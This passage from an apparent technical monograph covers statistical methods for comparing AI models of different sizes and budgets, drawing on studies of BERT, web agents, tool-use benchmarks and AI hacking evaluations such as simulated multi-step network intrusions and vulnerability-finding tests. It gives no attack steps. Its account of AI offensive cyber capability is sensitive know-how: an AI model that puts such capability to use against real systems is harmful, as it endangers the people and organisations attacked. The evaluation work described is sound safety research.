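In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing still typically cut the number of questions needed by more than half. But small differences take many questions to detect. Separating a model that scores 65% from one that scores 60% takes about 1,028 questions if their results correlate at 0.30.

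The method works only if both models face exactly the same instance. Jarmak found that one of the monograph's own experiment designs broke this requirement. The design altered the code repository before one system saw it but not for the other, so the two systems faced different tasks under the same name.

Even when two models are identical, chance makes discordant instances common, where one run succeeds and the other fails. If a model solves an instance with probability *p*, two of its runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 90% and 50% when *p* is 50%. Any comparison of model sizes needs this figure as its baseline.

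The baseline disagreement between two runs of the same agent can be high. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified is 7.5 of its 500 tasks. If results on different tasks are independent, the variance, about 56, equals the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's chance of solving a given task. Two runs should then disagree on twice that many tasks, about 112, although their totals usually differ by only ten or so. If a small and a large model disagreed on 112 tasks in single runs, that number alone would not be evidence that their skills differ.

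A real difference in success rates adds less disagreement than one might expect. For two models with success rates *p* and *q* on an instance, the probability that they disagree is (*p* − *q*)² higher than the average of their baselines, where a model's baseline is the probability that two of its own runs disagree. With success rates of 30% and 60%, the baselines are 42% and 48%, and the models disagree 54% of the time, only nine points above the 45% average.

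Comparing disagreement with the baseline can still reveal differences that McNemar's test misses. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the instances and 10% of the time on the other half, and a second model does the reverse. The discordant instances split evenly, so McNemar's test detects no difference. But the models disagree on 82% of instances, against a baseline of 18% between two runs of the same model. To measure that baseline, the evaluator has to run each model at least twice on every instance.

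### Why two models are too few

A curve with two adjustable numbers, such as difficulty and slope, can exactly fit the success rates of any two models if the more able model has the higher rate. Two models are therefore too few to check whether the curve has the right shape. Adding a floor and a ceiling makes four adjustable numbers, so checking the shape then requires at least five models.

The spacing of the models matters as well as their number. Either a low ceiling or a shallow slope could explain the earlier pair of models that succeeded 20% and 30% of the time on an instance. Telling the two explanations apart takes roughly 750 runs of a third model of ability 2, even if both give exact predictions. About 13 runs would be enough at ability 5, but the forecaster does not yet have a model of that ability. Older and weaker models are easy to obtain, but they add points at the bottom of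 the curve, where a ceiling has little effect.

Models from one family also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many tests that models with similar overall scores tend to do similarly on individual questions, and attributed this to similar training data and methods. This makes paired comparisons precise, but it also means the models tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* models' results have an average correlation of *r*, they count as roughly *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent models, so six models with an average correlation of 0.8 count as roughly 1.2.

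The similarity among the six models can help a forecaster who cares only about the next model in the family, since that model will probably share much of their training. It can mislead if the training changes. For example, all six models may fail an instance because their shared data left something out, and the next release's data may include it.

Comparisons can also overlap less obviously, by sharing a baseline. In the flight-delay study, the larger model improved the score by 0.0152 with a scaffold called pi and by 0.0055 with one called OpenCode. Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to a DeepSeek model also helped pi more than OpenCode. These two results aren't independent, because both are measured from the same runs of GLM-5.3 Flash, in which pi scored 0.0039 below OpenCode. If pi scored low in those runs by chance, both of its gains look larger than they are. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point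 this out and treat the pattern as something to test again.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Evaluators have to choose between testing more instances and running each one more often. Milletarì and Kundu's framework separates what each choice buys. For *M* instances with *N* runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

(*B* + *W*/*N*) / *M*

where *B* is the variance of the true success rates between instances, and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance from luck within an instance. More runs reduce only the luck, while more instances reduce both parts. In a simulation with 20 instances and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate instances would have given 2.5 points, which is far too confident.

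If the total number of runs is the only limit, it is therefore best to measure an average by running as many instances as possible once each. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that when *B* is five times *W*, 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40.

New instances cost money too, however, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, include this cost and derive the best number of runs:

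*N* = √((*W* × cost of an instance) / (*B* × cost of a run))

In one study of 99 programming problems, a typical model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repetition would narrow its margin of error by only 14%. Those models wrote each program in a single reply, and agents can be far less consistent. When Mustahsan and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent 64 times on the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, luck accounted for about 70% of the variance.

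Repetition also helps more when comparing two models. *B* then measures how much the *difference* between their success rates varies across instances, so an instance that is hard for both models no longer adds to it. Wang found that random variation between runs is usually larger than this remaining variation, so averaging over several runs can make a comparison much more precise.

Suppose an evaluator has $40,000 to compare a small and a large model. Writing and checking an instance costs $400, and running both models on it once costs $40. Let *W* be 0.2 for the two models together, close to what the SWE-bench Verified results imply, and let *B* be 0.02. The formula gives *N* = √((0.2 × 400) / (0.02 × 40)) = 10 runs of each model per instance, so the budget covers 50 instances. The table compares this with other ways to spend the same budget.

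| Runs of each model per instance | Instances | Standard error of the difference in average success | Success rate possible after no successes | Share of a kind of task that the sample could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4.9 points | 95% | 3% |
| 5 | 66 | 3.0 points | 45% | 4% |
| 10 | 50 | 2.8 points | 26% | 6% |
| 20 | 33 | 3.0 points | 14% | 9% |
| 59 | 14 | 4.1 points | 5% | 19% |

The last two columns are limits at 95% confidence. With 50 instances, for example, a kind of task that makes up 6% of the population could be missing from the sample.

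The overall comparison is about equally precise with anywhere from 5 to 20 runs, so the evaluator can choose the number based on the forecast's purpose. Twenty runs are better for judging whether the small model ever succeeds on a particular dangerous task. Five runs leave money for twice as many instances, which is better for finding kinds of task on which the models differ.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a way to give more runs to instances with more variable results, which makes the average more precise. This could be a mistake when forecasting single instances, because an instance that the agent has never solved appears to have no variation and would receive few of the extra runs that could reveal an occasional success. A forecaster would do better to run every instance a few times and then spend the remaining money on the instances without a success.

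### Testing many instances at once

An evaluator who tests 100 instances separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms even if the larger model is no different on any of them. Milletarì and Kundu compared the Qwen model before and after training without correcting for multiple tests. They found individually significant changes on 46 of 104 banking tasks, far more than chance would produce. In retail they found 10 of 98, and chance alone could account for about half of those.

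The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. For 100 instances, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.05%, and the number of runs needed to tell 30% from 60% rises from 42 of each model to about 100. Holm's version gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest probability with 5%/100, the next with 5%/99 and so on, and stops at the first probability that exceeds its threshold. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used Holm's version when they compared three pairs of scaffolds, and pi's larger gain remained significant.

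Both corrections limit the risk of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the instances it flags. With 100 instances, it compares the *k*th smallest probability with *k* × 0.05%, so the threshold for the twentieth is 1%. If 20 instances have clearly changed, about 63 runs of each model are enough to tell 30% from 60% at that threshold.

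For early warnings, where missing a change is worse than raising a false alarm, an evaluator can flag instances at the ordinary 5% threshold and then retest them. The retest needs new runs because some instances will have been flagged by chance. Among 100 instances with no real change, retesting would reduce the average number of false alarms from about five to 0.25. It cannot recover changes that the first test missed, though, and with ten runs of each model, the first test would miss three out of four changes from 30% to 60%.

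The same problem affects instances without a success. Suppose an agent fails all ten runs on 40 of 100 instances. For an instance chosen beforehand, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than 26%. But the evaluator picked out these 40 because of their results, and the agent may have been unlucky on some of them. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the evaluator has to allow for success rates of up to 53%. Lowering that limit to about 26% would take 26 runs on each instance.

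## Experiments that give the same tasks to models of different sizes

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, asked whether a larger model does better on every instance or only on average. Comparing model sizes across thousands of instances produces many false alarms, and this early study was largely about how to remove them. The researchers used BERT, a language model that sorts text into categories and cannot act as an agent. In the main test, MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

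One copy of the largest BERT did worse than one copy of the next size down on 4.5% of instances and better on 7%. But two copies of the smaller size, trained identically except for random choices in the last stage, disagreed on 8% of instances, although their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. Comparing a single pair of models therefore could not show which of the larger model's losses were due to its size rather than to chance.

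Zhong and colleagues trained five sizes of BERT, from 4 layers to 24. For each size, they trained ten models from scratch and then fine-tuned each one five separate times, which gave them 50 copies per size. They defined a size's success rate on an instance as the share of its 50 copies that got the instance right.

### A baseline for false discoveries

Even with 50 copies, the larger size will look worse on some instances by luck. To estimate how many, Zhong and colleagues randomly split the models into two groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones, and compared the groups the same way they had compared the sizes. Both groups have the same mix of sizes, so any difference between them is due to luck.

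On MNLI, the largest BERT's success rate was at least 40 points below the smallest one's on 4.22% of instances. The shuffled groups showed a loss that large on only 0.35%. The difference is 3.87%, so the largest BERT was truly worse on at least about 4% of instances, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. This figure is a minimum because, on instances where the larger size is no worse, the shuffled groups are at least as likely as the real ones to show a loss this large. Subtracting their rate therefore removes at least as many chance losses as the real comparison is expected to contain.

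The Benjamini–Hochberg method gave a minimum of only 1.9% for the same models. For the two largest sizes, it found no losses, while the shuffled baseline gave 1.2%. However, the baseline is less useful to forecasters in one respect, because it estimates how many instances got worse but does not identify them.

Faulty answer keys explain some of the losses. Without knowing which were which, one of the researchers read ordinary instances mixed with instances that the smallest BERT nearly always got right and the largest nearly always got wrong. On MNLI, the official answer was clearly correct for 66% of the instances with a large loss and 86% of the others, and clearly wrong for 9% and 5% respectively. Many of the losses were therefore on instances with correct official answers, and Zhong and colleagues found no pattern in them.

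To test whether instances that improve from one model size to the next keep improving, Zhong and colleagues compared instances on which the middle size had about the same success rate. Those that had gained more between the smallest and middle sizes also tended to gain more between the middle and largest. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.33, and reached 0.40 for sizes that were closer together. Without this restriction, the correlation between successive gains was zero, but that was misleading because an instance that has already risen from 0% to 100% cannot rise further.

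For a given success rate at the middle size, a larger earlier gain means a lower starting point. So if the middle size solves two instances 50% of the time, the one that a smaller model solved less often is more likely to improve further. This helps only a little, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation. It helps least with early warnings, because the correlation was 0.03 on instances that the middle size solved at most 10% of the time.

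Evaluators of modern agents run one released model many times rather than training 50 copies of it. This averages out random variation between runs, but not variation from training. That variation was substantial in BERT, where two models of the same size, each trained from scratch, disagreed on about one MNLI instance in ten. If a small model fails an instance and a large one solves it, a separately trained copy of the small model might have solved it too.

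### Agents trained on the same data

Studies of agents come closest to isolating the effect of size when one team trains models of several sizes on the same data. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fara-1.5* with agents that operate a web browser from screenshots. They trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (4B, 9B and 27B) on the same examples and ran each model three times on three sets of web tasks. The table also includes their previous model, Fara-7B, and an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose successful runs they used as training examples.

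| Test | Fara-7B | New 4B | New 9B | New 27B | GPT-5.4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 73.5% | 80.8% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 93.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 34.1% | 57.3% | 63.4% | 72.3% | 83.4% |
| WebTailBench v1.5 | 24.1% | 27.4% | 32.3% | 40.2% | 57.4% |

Among the three new models, success rose with size on every test, by between 8.5 and 15 points from the smallest to the largest.

The smaller models took more steps on average because they failed more often, and failed runs often continue until the limit of 100 actions. When Awadallah and colleagues looked only at tasks that all three models had solved, successful runs took about the same number of steps at every size, apart from a small gap for the 4B model on WebTailBench. The larger models gained their advantage on hard tasks that few runs solve. Models also solved some of these tasks when given extra attempts, but on WebTailBench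 even the 27B model left a substantial share unsolved after three attempts.

The training data was the same only in this last stage. Awadallah and colleagues started from Qwen3.5 models that Alibaba had already trained, so any differences in that earlier training may also affect the comparison. The models learn by imitating the GPT-5.4 agent's runs, so Awadallah and colleagues treat the agent's score as a rough upper bound for this kind of training. The 27B model is already within about four points of that score on WebVoyager. If a still larger model stopped improving there, the cause could be the training examples rather than the tasks.

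In a separate safety test, models of all three sizes refused all 111 harmful requests. The test might still miss a decline in refusals that appears only on subtler requests.

Model size matters more as tasks get longer. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 753 search and coding tasks to four Qwen3 models, from 4B to 32B, and grouped the tasks by how long human experts needed for them. On tasks that took experts at most six seconds, the smallest model's score was 87% of the largest model's on search and 92% on coding. On tasks that took between 12.5 minutes and an hour, it was 25% on search and 17% on coding. An evaluator who tested only the quick tasks would have greatly underestimated the effect of size on the longer ones.

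The quick and slow tasks differed in more than length. Alazraki and colleagues took tasks from several existing tests and wrote extra multiple-choice questions so that they had enough easy coding tasks. Lucky guesses on these questions narrow the gap between small and large models on the easy tasks.

Siraj and Barbati tested the effect of task length with 15 open models on two artificial agent tasks. For pairs of models, they used each model's reliability and resource use per step to predict the task length at which the model needing fewer resources per completed task would change. The prediction fell within the observed range for 72 of 88 such crossovers. This supports the idea that small differences per step grow into large ones over a long task, at least on artificial tasks.

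### Family and training

Differences in training can outweigh differences in size. On Online-Mind2Web, the new 9B model beat Fara-7B by 29.3 points, about twice the gain from 4B to 27B. It had a newer starting model as well as new training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. In a more controlled experiment, Awadallah and colleagues took the 9B Qwen3.5 model and added training runs on replicas of four websites. Success on the real sites rose from 73.4% to 83.4% with no change in size.

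In *Herding CATs*, Agostino and D'Souza (2026) compared 22 models from nine families, with 0.6B to 35B parameters, on 115 practical computer tasks such as handling files, searching the web and passing work to other agents. A 4B Qwen3 model solved 84 tasks, while Google's 27B Gemma 3 solved 65. They conclude that using tools is a separate skill, which some developers train for much more than others.

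They also write that scores rise steadily with size within each family, but their results include three exceptions. The 8B Qwen3 model solved nine fewer tasks than the 4B one, the 4B Qwen3.5 model five fewer than the 2B one, and the 27B Gemma 3 model two fewer than the 12B one. These gaps could be due to luck or to the test conditions, since each model had six minutes per task on consumer hardware, where larger models usually run more slowly.

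Agents could retry a failed task up to five times after seeing the error message. These retries raised success by about 20 points on web searches but only about 3 points on passing work to other agents, the hardest category for every model. A different retry rule would therefore have changed some solve sets much more than others.

Leading commercial models scored above 90% on the same 115 tasks, so each failed at most 11. Most of the tasks that the local models failed were therefore model-limited. Likewise, if two sizes in one family both fail a single instance but a model from another family solves it under the same conditions, the instance is not fully capped. Better training alone might then let the next model in the first family solve it.

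### Tasks that every model fails

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) also found that size was a poor predictor of scores among smaller models. One 4B model outscored every 7B and 8B model they tested, and the 8B models ranged from 13% to 22%. Their results are more useful for what they show about failures that models share.

Researchers ran 24 models on 750 tasks in which an agent has to use outside tools, such as databases and financial data services. To create each task, they let an agent pursue a goal with live tools, then had a language model turn its successful run into a checklist of effects that any solution must produce. A task counted as solved only if the model passed it in all three runs. The best model solved 51% of the tasks and the worst 7%. Of the 750 tasks, 31% were solved by no model and 2% by all 24.

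The models fail on the same tasks far more often than they would by chance. The test contains about 230 tasks that all 24 models failed. If each model had solved its share of tasks at random, the probability of all 24 failing a given task would be about one in 4,000, and the test would probably contain no such task. These tasks are hard for all the models partly because of their length. On average, models solved 39% of tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools and 13% of those that needed five or more.

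The strict scoring rule may explain some of the shared failures. If all 24 models had a 30% success rate on a task, each would have a 2.7% chance of passing three runs in a row, and the chance that none of them did would be 52%.

Some of the tasks are also faulty. Kamiński and colleagues checked each task's original successful run against the task's own checklist, and 104 of the 750 runs did not pass. The tasks with failing runs were 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved. Since 31% of all the tasks went unsolved, this implies that about 95 of the 104 did, or about two-fifths of the unsolved tasks.

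For the remaining 140 or so, the original run passed the checklist, so a solution exists. But a model that finds a different solution could still fail. Kamiński and colleagues gave every model the same conditions by using recorded tool responses, so a call with no recorded response returns an error message. People reviewed the results of one of the better models, and in 230 of 461 reviews of an automatic fail, the reviewer would have passed it. A stronger model might find more of these unrecorded solutions and get no credit for them.

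The scaffold can also make models look more alike than they are. In the main test, each agent saw a short list that included every tool it needed. Kamiński and colleagues then took 150 of the tasks and hid the tools in a catalogue of 1,168, from which a search program picked eight for the agent. Scores for four models fell from 37–54% to 21–31%, and the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 17 points to 9. Each score is uncertain by about eight points, but one would expect the gap to narrow, because every model fails if the search program misses a necessary tool. An evaluator who used only this scaffold could underestimate how much a better model would help.

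### Totals and solve sets in hacking tests

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on 25 November 2026, ranks models on 100 "labs", practice targets with flaws in websites or in the interfaces between programs. Agents get no source code or hints, and they solve a lab only by proving all four stages of an attack. All the models use the same scaffold and can retry once. The table shows some of the results.

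| Model | Labs solved (of 100) | Stages proven (of 400) | Tokens used (millions) | Minutes per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 178 | 705 | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 168 | 4,660 | 24.7 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 12 | 117 | 608 | 25.0 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 6 | 86 | 541 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 115 | 1,100 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8 | 102 | 911 | 25.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 18 | 44 | 2.5 |

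Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have nearly the same total, although DeepSeek's tokens cost less than a hundredth as much. Price is only a rough sign of size, but a gap that wide suggests that DeepSeek's model is much smaller. It also used more than six times as many tokens, so the comparison does not hold the token budget fixed.

The totals don't show how many labs Opus and DeepSeek's model both solved. The overlap is 21 labs if Opus solved every lab that DeepSeek's model solved, but only about five if the two models' successes were independent. The two GLM models tied at eight labs, but GLM-5.3 proved 13 more stages than the smaller one, so size may have helped on labs that it could not finish.

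MiMo V2.6 Pro solved twice as many labs as the Flash version. This lead is significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test only if Pro solved every lab that Flash solved. If Flash solved one lab that Pro did not, the probability of a split this uneven arising by chance rises from 3% to 7%.

The totals also don't show how many labs no model solved. The totals of all 20 ranked models are consistent with any number from 0 to 78.

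Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved none of the labs. It may lack the skill, but it also spent only 2.5 minutes on each lab, while most of the other models spent about 25. It used 6% as many tokens as Opus. It proved 18 stages, so it could begin some attacks. A scaffold that kept it working might raise its score, unless it stopped because it had run out of approaches.

BB Arena tested 31 configurations and left 11 out of the ranking because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten labs. Their failures reflect refusals as well as skill, so the ranking may omit some of the most capable models.

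### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of this skill, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports an improvement, most clearly in simulated multi-step attacks.

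Some people had doubted this jump because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to do about as well. Epoch AI attributes the apparent tie to the tests, some of which had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and many of which were nearly saturated. Newer and harder tests separated the models clearly. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws permit the attack that the test demands, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

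Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, is one of the tests that Mythos Preview has nearly saturated. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* reports eight models' scores on each task. Researchers could use these scores to find the tasks that all eight models failed. If Mythos Preview now solves any of those in the same environment, they were too hard for the eight models, and the environment wasn't capping the scores.

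It is less clear whether Mythos Preview is much better at *finding* flaws, because Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of finding them in source code. Epoch AI instead looked at 21 notable organisations, whose counts of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. On curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

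### Small models pointed at the right code

Some of the evidence that weaker models can find the same flaws comes from AISLE, a company with a commercial interest in the result because it runs its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight cheap models, most of them open. All eight found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. That model has 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time, so whether it counts as small depends on which number is used.

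A model that called all code vulnerable would also have had a perfect score on FreeBSD, so that score alone doesn't show that a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code. AISLE later gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each, and 12 of the 18 runs still reported a flaw. Only one model was right about both the vulnerable and repaired versions every time. Fort also reports that small models often beat larger ones at recognising harmless code, but that test used one short program, which is too little to support a general claim about size.

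*Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, tests how much the choice of code had helped. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the models included Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and open models, and they had access to various tools. None found the flaw when Semgrep asked them to search the whole file that contained it. They came closer when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function, but none reliably identified the right flaw.

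Semgrep argues that models find the flaw reliably only when given a precise description of how it works, and that AISLE's prompts supplied one. Fort describes the additions to the FreeBSD prompt as background on how the function receives outside data. Either way, pointing models to the function made the task easier, and the added information probably made it easier still. AISLE and Semgrep used different models and prompts, so their results can't show how much each kind of help contributed.

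Semgrep's whole-file test also shows how shared failure can mislead. Open models and leading commercial models all failed to find the flaw, as they would have on a capped instance, yet Mythos Preview had already found it. Anthropic used its own scaffold and may have spent far more on the search, so the stronger model may not fully explain the success, but some agent could clearly find the flaw.

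## Successive models compared at growing token budgets

The token budget can affect results as much as skill does, because an agent that runs out of tokens fails even if it could have finished with more. Suppose an older model needs about 20 million tokens to break into a server and a newer one needs about 12 million. With a budget of 5 million tokens both models fail, with 15 million only the newer one succeeds, and with 50 million both succeed. The evaluator's choice of budget therefore determines whether these two models produce a shared failure, a discordant instance or a shared success.

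At 5 million tokens the instance looks capped, because the limit comes from the test's budget rather than the model. It would stay unsolved until a model could solve it with a quarter of the tokens the older model needs. At 15 million tokens it is clearly model-limited. A forecast based on small-budget runs can therefore badly underestimate what the next model would do with a larger budget.

### The longest tasks run out of tokens first

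*More compute, more capability*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares how long tasks take humans with how many tokens agents need for them. It covers 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents. For each task, AISI used the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded. If one task took humans ten times as long as another, agents typically needed five to ten times as many tokens for it. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. Wasteful agents alone don't explain the trend, because it holds for the successes that used the fewest tokens.

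A fixed budget therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first, whichever model they use. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. AISI first reported this figure in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular that raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded every model as failing all of these tasks. Even at the larger limit, the average run cost only about $10, so most of the expense comes from repeating runs over many tasks.

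The effect is extreme on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence to steal data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens, a late version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* No model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens, so both would have failed every attempt if they had been stopped at 20 million.

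Counting completed steps shows differences between models that are lost in a pass-or-fail score. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, counted steps for the Chinese model Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a completed attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

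### Gains from larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much a larger token budget helps across seven benchmarks and 12 models. They ran six Opus and GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the five main benchmarks, which are outside security. For hacking, they reused AISI's runs of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and of five models on The Last Ones. Each model had five runs per task, except on the main benchmarks, where it had five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

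Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. When an agent's history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. Agents in the main experiment could keep submitting answers, and on tasks marked right or wrong, a run counted as a success if any answer was correct.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the token budget evaluators usually allow and the largest one tested. The last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

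| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
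| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small only because its usual token budget was already large and the researchers raised it by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, Terminal-Bench scores rose almost as much as FrontierMath scores. SWE-Bench Pro also started from a large budget, but its scores rose slowly even after allowing for that.

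The two largest gains are uncertain because their reported spreads, 10 to 11 points, are nearly as large as the gains themselves. FrontierMath also contributed only 12 problems, so one problem is worth about eight points. The hacking results rest on more tasks. All ten models' success rates on those tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are lower bounds.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

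A higher total can mean that a newer model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often or needs fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. A model's *reach* is the share of tasks it solves in at least two of five runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky single successes. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach, and *reliability* is the share of its runs on those tasks that succeed.

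They then estimated how each quantity changed with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
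| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

Reach rose on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, while token use clearly fell on only four. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability. That is a fair summary overall, but token use on hacking tasks also fell substantially. The reduction is smaller, about 60%, when the comparison includes only the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, but this is still a large drop in the tokens needed for an attack.

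Total token use can rise even while agents become more efficient, because they may take on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this increase from the use of more tokens on the same amount of work. An evaluator who looked only at average tokens per run could mistake larger tasks for waste.

On the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, reach grew significantly more on harder tasks. The hacking estimates imply a gain of about 72 points on a task that the other models solve 30 points less often than average, but only 26 points on one they solve 30 points more often than average. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a newer model can't add an easy task to its reach if the oldest model already solved it. Still, newer models often improve most on the tasks that older models fail and that evaluators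 might write off as capped.

The rule of two successes in five also makes reach depend on reliability. If the success rate on a task rises from 10% for one model to 60% for its successor, the chance that the task counts as within reach rises from 8% to 91%, even though the older model could already solve it occasionally. A gain in reach therefore doesn't always mean that the new model can do something the older one couldn't.

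If newer models differed only in efficiency, a forecaster could imitate the next model by giving the current one more tokens. METR (2026) explains that each new generation would then shift the curve of score against budget to the left. METR sees some reason to think that new models instead reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any budget. Results on FrontierMath support this, though they come from few problems. The scores of the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later models kept improving at larger budgets. Giving a current model more tokens is therefore a useful way to check whether the budget caused a failure, but it cannot replace testing the stronger model.

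### Why single tasks switch on suddenly

The success rate across all tasks rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, but on a single task it stays near zero at small budgets, climbs steeply over a narrow range and then levels off. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a model's successful runs on one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale, which explains this shape. They model a run as a random walk that moves towards the solution in many small, partly random steps.

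When a task has many stages, an agent's success rate can rise from low to high over a narrow range of token budgets. Suppose a task has 100 stages, and each takes 120,000 tokens on average with a standard deviation just as large. Short and long stages mostly cancel out, so the whole task takes 12 million tokens on average with a standard deviation of only 1.2 million. The agent would finish about 10% of its runs with a budget of 10.5 million tokens and about 90% with 13.5 million. If success came instead from a lucky guess that was equally likely at any moment, a 90% success rate would take 22 times as many tokens as a 10% rate.

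This is also why one long run isn't equivalent to several short ones. A single run of 20 million tokens would almost certainly finish the 100-stage task, while ten runs of 2 million each would all fail. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into ten shorter runs began to help at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, whose questions need no long series of actions, but only at 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro.

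The number of solved tasks rises smoothly with the token budget because different tasks become solvable at different points, which is also why it can rise smoothly with ability. If as many tasks need 1 to 2 million tokens as need 2 to 4 million or 4 to 8 million, every doubling of the budget adds the same number of solved tasks. AISI saw roughly this pattern in its hacking suite.

When the token budget is close to what a task requires, a modest gain in efficiency can look like a new ability. In the invented example, the agent finishes about 5% of its runs with a budget of 10 million tokens. A newer model that needs a quarter fewer tokens per stage finishes about 87% with the same budget, although only its efficiency has improved. With 20 million tokens, both models would finish nearly every time.

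Running each task at a few token budgets would expose such cases, but large budgets are expensive. Jorgensen and colleagues report that 20 runs cut off at one million tokens were enough to tell successive model generations apart, but that it remained hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would be able to complete.

### Trends at small and large budgets

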